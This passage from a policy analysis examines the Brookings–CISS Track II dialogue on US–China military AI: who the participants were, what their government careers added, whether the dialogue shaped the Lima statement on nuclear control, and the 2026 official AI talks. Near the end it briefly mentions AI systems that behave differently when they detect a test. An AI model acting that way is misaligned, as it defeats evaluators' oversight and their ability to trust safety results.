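| Other university scholars | 2 | Li Ruishen, Xu Yuan |
| CISS nonresident fellow, no other post given | 1 | Zhu Rongsheng |

Lu and Li Ruishen were also nonresident fellows of CISS, so nine of the 17 had a title there. Wu was a professor elsewhere at Tsinghua. The six staff members included a project manager and a research assistant, who may have organized the work more than they shaped its arguments.

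Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling had both retired as senior colonels, a rank just below major general. Xu had been a research fellow in strategic studies at China's National Defense University, and Zhang had taught in its national security college. The university is separate from Kerr's employer of the same name in Washington. Xu and Zhang may have helped write the crisis scenarios. At the Brookings event, Lu thanked Schneider and some Chinese colleagues for the scenarios, and the automated transcript refers to one of the colleagues as "senior counsel", which could be a mishearing of "senior colonel".

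Liu Chong directed the international security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). Lu was deputy director of an institute on public policy and innovation at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. By June 2026 he had moved to Tongji University as a professor and vice dean.

The list includes few people who build AI. Liu Wei ran a laboratory on how people and computers work together, which is close to the problem Fu had called the ultimate challenge. Nobody on the list worked for an AI company, whereas the American team included Sellitto from Anthropic. If Xiao is right that companies hold much of the best knowledge about advanced AI, the named Chinese participants had little direct access to it, though members whom CISS did not name may have filled this gap.

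### Zhu Qichao and the idea of a private citizen

Zhu Qichao was the named participant with the closest ties to the Chinese military. In October 2021, when he was project lead, CISS listed him as deputy director of the Institute for Defense Technology and Strategic Studies at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. He moderated the fifth round's session on escalation. CISS called him a professor and gave no military rank. He is not on the 2024 list, and CISS has not explained why.

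Hass's definition of Track II excludes people with a current government affiliation. That works well for someone like Kahl, who left the Pentagon on a clear date. People in Washington often move between government and think tanks this way, so it is usually possible to say whether someone is in government.

Zhu had a government affiliation, because his university belonged to the armed forces whose weapons he had come to discuss. The Americans could not easily tell whether he was giving his own opinion, repeating the PLA's position or trying out an idea on its behalf. The problem is similar but milder with experts at state think tanks such as CICIR, which does not command troops. The May 2026 newsletter article treats a CICIR essay as part of China's domestic debate, not as official policy. Even so, these experts have a government affiliation by Hass's definition, because their institutes belong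 to the state.

The two retired colonels fit Hass's idea of Track II better, since they were former officials. In the June 2026 collection, Sun Chenghao also described unofficial dialogue as work for think tanks, scholars and "retired military officers". That would exclude anyone still serving, so the Chinese team's idea of Track II may be similar to Hass's. Neither team kept to it strictly. Kerr worked for a US military university, and Fu held her post in the legislature for years after leaving the foreign ministry.

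### Do the Chinese members speak with one voice?

At the public event in January 2025, Hass told the panel that his Chinese colleagues seemed more skeptical than the Americans about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all. The three Chinese colleagues on the panel each responded differently.

Dong Ting, who studies technology and nontraditional security at CISS, accepted that there was a gap and gave a philosophical and a commercial explanation for it. In Dong's account, Chinese thinkers see intelligence as something that grows through experience and setbacks without ever being complete, while Western thinkers also believe in knowledge that goes beyond experience, so they find it easier to imagine AGI as an achievable goal. Dong also said that American investors will pay for long-term research, while Chinese startups have to make money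 quickly and so concentrate on practical uses.

Lu Chuanying, who works on cybersecurity, began by saying that he was not speaking for China. He said that systems trained on ever more data were good at producing text and images and would keep improving, but he predicted that the current approach would not lead to AGI. He added that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually.

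Xiao rejected the idea of a single Chinese view. She said that some Chinese scientists strongly believed AGI was coming and that others did not, apparently giving Lu as an example. She described the debate in China as fierce.

Xiao's answer counts against Dong's philosophical explanation, because Chinese scientists should not be so divided about AGI if a national tradition made people doubt it. Dong also said that many Chinese experts expected a breakthrough within about five years and mainly doubted that large language models were the only route. Learning from experience is not a purely Chinese idea either, since Locke and Hume based their philosophy on it. The commercial explanation is more convincing because it explains what companies choose to build without assuming that a whole country thinks alike.

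Lu's emphasis later changed. In his essay for the June 2026 collection, he called AGI a strategic issue for states. He wrote that the United States pursues it by relying on a few companies to build ever more capable models, while China does so by spreading computing power and practical applications across its economy. He noted that China's strategy documents do not use the term AGI. He still thought it very uncertain whether anyone would achieve AGI, but he did not repeat his prediction that current methods would fail.

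So the Chinese members do not simply recite an agreed position, though AGI is an easy subject to disagree on in public because nobody on the panel had to contradict Chinese policy. Their answers about the military are a harder test of their independence. When asked about an arms race, Lu said China was worried about one and was restraining itself. Qi Haotian of Peking University, another member of the team, was blunter in the June 2026 collection, where he said the two countries could "win the race but lose security". He wrote that China had repeatedly denied seeking an AI arms race, but that in reality neither country was willing to look weak, so each treated the other's new deployments as a reason to catch up.

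When a journalist asked the panel how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, only Schneider answered. She said that nobody there could speak for either military, and that the United States had published its policies while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for something similar from China. That was not quite fair, because China had issued a position paper on regulating military AI in December 2021. But by Qi's account, the Pentagon had a directive requiring senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, while China mostly urged all states to be prudent and supported rules at the United Nations. None of the three Chinese panelists mentioned the position paper or said what rules the PLA had set for itself.

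## What government careers added to the dialogue's credibility, and what they could not

Former officials can give a dialogue credibility with their own government, the other side's team, and outsiders who judge it by its publications. The same career can help with one audience and hurt with another. For example, Kahl's time at the Pentagon gave him contacts in Washington but also tied him to one administration.

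### Who needed convincing

Former officials have an obvious advantage with their own government because they know whom to call. The best description of this comes from what appears to be a separate series of US–China talks, which met in Thailand in May 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, an unnamed participant in that series said former officials can "just go talk to our old colleagues and basically debrief over a beer". That participant's team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to see them again afterwards.

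Kahl and Hass could have done the same, but there is no public record of it. The documented route for Brookings and CISS is more formal, through the official observers and summary reports that Xiao and Zhu described. Xiao and Zhu did not say whether any official acted on a report.

A career in government also teaches people to read official signals. In the July 2026 Brookings podcast, Edelman asked Hass, who had helped run Xi's previous state visit to Washington, what two presidents are ordering when they announce talks on AI. Hass pointed out that Trump and Xi knew when they made their announcement in May that they would meet again in September, so they were setting an expectation of some progress by then. He was right, as officials held their first exchange on AI just before the September summit. The inference wasn't difficult, but someone who has prepared a summit is more likely to make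 it.

A former official's rank also helps in dealing with the other team. Fu, a former vice minister, and Allen, a retired general, could treat each other as equals, and each could assume the other knew influential people. Their matching rank probably helped start the talks, but such a match doesn't seem to have been necessary to keep them going. Kahl's counterparts in Bali, Venice and Dubai came from CISS's academic leadership and are not known to have held comparable government posts, yet attendance continued to grow.

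At the January 2025 Brookings event, Hass asked Meserole and Xiao Qian what others could learn from the dialogue. Neither mentioned anyone's former government post, though they may have taken its value for granted. Meserole credited privacy, dinners and exercises that kept everyone focused on specific problems. Xiao said that both teams thought the subject too important to drop and that their countries could not risk misunderstanding each other.

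Former officials, unlike scholars, can also speak from experience when they tell the other team how their government would react in a crisis. The Thailand group used a scenario in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. Its members soon recognized that nobody would believe it was an accident. The former official told DefenseScoop that this made the Chinese participants realize that general principles would not be enough.

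Outside observers have much less information. They cannot read the summary reports or check who attended, so they may rely on the titles of the few people whose names are public. Kahl's former title is good evidence that the American team understood how the Pentagon makes decisions, but not that the Chinese government accepted anything the teams discussed. Reputations can also suffer, as Allen's did when the FBI investigated him.

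### Did the dialogue lead to the Lima statement?

The Lima statement is the best test of whether the dialogue influenced governments, because the two teams endorsed the same principle before the governments did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration commits the US to human control of nuclear decisions |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI |
| April 2024 | Hass and Kahl report that the two teams agree on human control |
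| May 2024 | Officials hold the first AI talks in Geneva |
| August 2024 | Brookings publishes its first glossary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control in Lima |

At the January 2025 event, Kahl said that keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the areas of agreement from the dialogue, and that he was "proud to say" the two presidents had endorsed it. His wording suggests that the dialogue influenced the presidents, though he didn't quite claim that it had. Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

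Forrest's explanation is hard to accept. The experts announced their nuclear understanding four months before the glossary appeared, so they did not need a published glossary to reach it. The first six terms they discussed for the glossary, which Brookings listed in April 2024, covered subjects such as autonomy, lethality and unmanned systems, but not nuclear weapons. The two teams also published separate glossaries rather than a shared one.

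The American half of the Lima statement can be explained without the dialogue. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy at the time. When he joined the dialogue a year later, he already knew that Washington would accept the principle, because it had done so publicly. His career was clearly useful here, but the idea may have passed from the government to the dialogue rather than the reverse.

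Any influence that mattered would therefore have been on Beijing, but there is little evidence of it. Xiao and Zhu, both CISS scholars, published their account of the project in the same month as Hass and Kahl. They wrote that experts on both sides stressed the role of humans in managing a crisis, but they did not mention an understanding on nuclear weapons. They also thought the American election made it unlikely that the two governments would discuss military AI soon. The presidents discussed it seven months later. If CISS's reports were persuading officials in Beijing, Xiao and Zhu do not seem to have known about it.

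Xiao did not mention Lima in January 2025 either, when she listed what the project had done. She may have had good reason to be modest, since a Chinese scholar gains little by claiming to have influenced Xi.

Official diplomacy is the main rival explanation. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear agreement. But this claim also relies on the agreement having come after the talks, and it is hard to reconcile with Hass's description of them as "shambolic". A bad first meeting can still lead to an agreement, especially if officials keep working afterwards, but the article does not describe how this one did.

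Other unofficial talks may also deserve some credit. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in the Thailand series, cited AI in nuclear command and control as a reason for holding such talks. An unnamed participant in that series told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been on the list of results from the 2023 Biden–Xi summit without unofficial dialogues. Even if that is true, it is not evidence of which dialogue made the difference.

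The sequence proves that the teams were not simply repeating what Biden and Xi had said in Lima. If Hass and Kahl described the understanding accurately, it also shows that some Chinese experts with ties to the state were comfortable with the principle by April 2024. Washington would have found that useful to know before asking Beijing for the same commitment. To show that the dialogue influenced either government, someone would need to produce a summary report that officials used to prepare for Lima, or an official from either side would need to say that the dialogue changed their mind.

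The statement was also easy to make. Neither president had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and the American president only had to repeat existing policy. Governments are less likely to need outside experts to persuade them to make such an easy promise. The dialogue may have contributed slightly to the statement, but the case that it did more is weak.

### Doubts about unofficial talks

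Hass said on the podcast that he had met skepticism about Track II in government and since leaving it. Edelman answered with his point about deniability and compared Track II to his old UN group on cybersecurity, where governments could adopt or disregard the experts' conclusions.

This explains why a government might tolerate an unofficial dialogue, but it does not show that the dialogue achieves anything. Deniability makes that harder to find out, because an official who uses an idea from the dialogue can pretend it came from somewhere else, and participants can claim influence that nobody can refute.

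The participants may also be unable to put what they agree on into practice. By Schneider's own account, they speak for neither military, which limits what an outsider should conclude from any agreement between the teams. If Kahl and a Chinese scholar agreed that pilots should approve every use of force, their agreement would not change any pilot's orders.

The Chinese members' closer ties to the state make their candor harder to judge, but those ties can also be useful. An American who wants a message to reach the PLA might prefer a professor at a PLA university to an independent scholar. Still, an unofficial participant, however well connected, can't supply approval from China's leaders. Discussing the government talks in October 2026, Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings' China center, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that it mattered to have a "green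 light from the top in China".

Participants could also reveal too much. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) described two ways this could happen in talks about advanced AI. Participants might pass on knowledge that helps a rival build more dangerous systems, or they might disclose how capable their own country's systems are, which could let a rival target a weakness. Some would share such information deliberately to build trust, while others might let it slip, for example when discussing their country's research investments.

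Former officials increase this risk because they may know more secrets than scholars do. Much of what the Brookings and CISS teams did looks fairly safe, since they compared published definitions and debated hypothetical crises. The unpublished memos on how AI systems fail are harder to assess. A memo would reveal secrets if it described a fault in a particular American or Chinese weapon, but not if it only explained that machine learning can fail in unexpected ways.

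The former official in the Thailand series assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and welcomed it as a quick way to get a message to Beijing. That is a good answer to concerns about spying when the Americans want China to hear something, but it does not help if someone lets slip a secret.

Former officials discussing the new government talks argued that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Beijing presumably gains similar insight into the United States. It is unclear whether this mutual insight is dangerous. Guest and Williams noted that formal models give conflicting results on whether rivals race more recklessly when they know more about each other's progress.

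Guest and Williams wrote that US policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. As evidence, they cited demands by Republicans on a congressional select committee and an interview with Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. These complaints concern dialogue with China in general, not the Brookings project. They also apply better to governments, which can trade away tariffs and sanctions, than to a think tank.

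Hass and Edelman worked in Obama's White House and Kahl in Biden's Pentagon. Those ties could plausibly have become a handicap when Trump returned to office in January 2025, though this is not documented. Political appointees leave when the presidency changes hands, so Kahl would have had fewer former colleagues to brief. The Treasury has since taken the lead on AI talks with China, and none of the careers described above includes a post there.

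The dialogue began during Trump's first term and completed three more rounds in the 13 months after his return, which suggests that the Chinese team still thought the Americans worth meeting. Edelman saw "real nonpartisan continuity" in the fact that successive presidents had discussed technology with Xi. There is no public evidence on whether anyone in the Trump administration was listening to the American participants.

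### What the official talks needed

Hass blamed the failure in Geneva on poor diplomatic preparation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead attributes it to the two governments' decision to send general diplomats and security officials, who lacked both technical knowledge of advanced AI and authority over it. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the talks, instead of its arms control department.

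Former diplomats can help a lot if Hass is right, because they know how to settle an agenda before the principals meet. But if Asia Society is right, the talks mainly need people who test AI models and have the power to act on the results, and neither country has many of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the government's deepest expertise in testing advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. China has no agency with clear power to evaluate the risks of such models. The Brookings team had some technical knowledge through Sellitto and Meserole but no authority.

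Both explanations have some merit, but Asia Society overstates its own. It says that who staffed the Geneva channel was the main reason it did not survive the change of US administration. A new president replaces senior White House staff anyway, so technical experts might not have saved it. Six months after Geneva, the same governments also produced the Lima statement, which Asia Society calls their only concrete understanding on AI so far. Diplomats can agree on a one-sentence principle without knowing how to test a model, but they would struggle to compare safety tests, which is closer to what experts now want from the talks. At the October event where Chan spoke, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently when they detect a test.

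The new official dialogue has met at least once. After Trump and Xi agreed to it in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they began about four months later. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 16 September that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" that weekend. The Chinese commerce ministry then confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent called the wider meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

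At the summit later that week, the presidents agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. On 8 October, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the journalist to the responsible Chinese department, according to the news site Wallstreetcn (2026). On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin (2026) still described the next round as due that month. It is unclear whether that round took place.

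No member of the Brookings or CISS team is known to have taken part in the September talks, but their ideas may have had more success. In May, and again three weeks before the summit, Xiao called for a way to communicate about AI incidents. In 2025, Kahl had proposed standard procedures for such communication. The presidents then agreed to something very similar.

This resembles the Lima case and calls for the same caution. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who is not on CISS's published list of team members, also proposed incident reporting and crisis communication in May. The idea was already common among people who study the subject, so the presidents' advisers could have found it in many places. The governments have also left much of the practical work undone. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that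 public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
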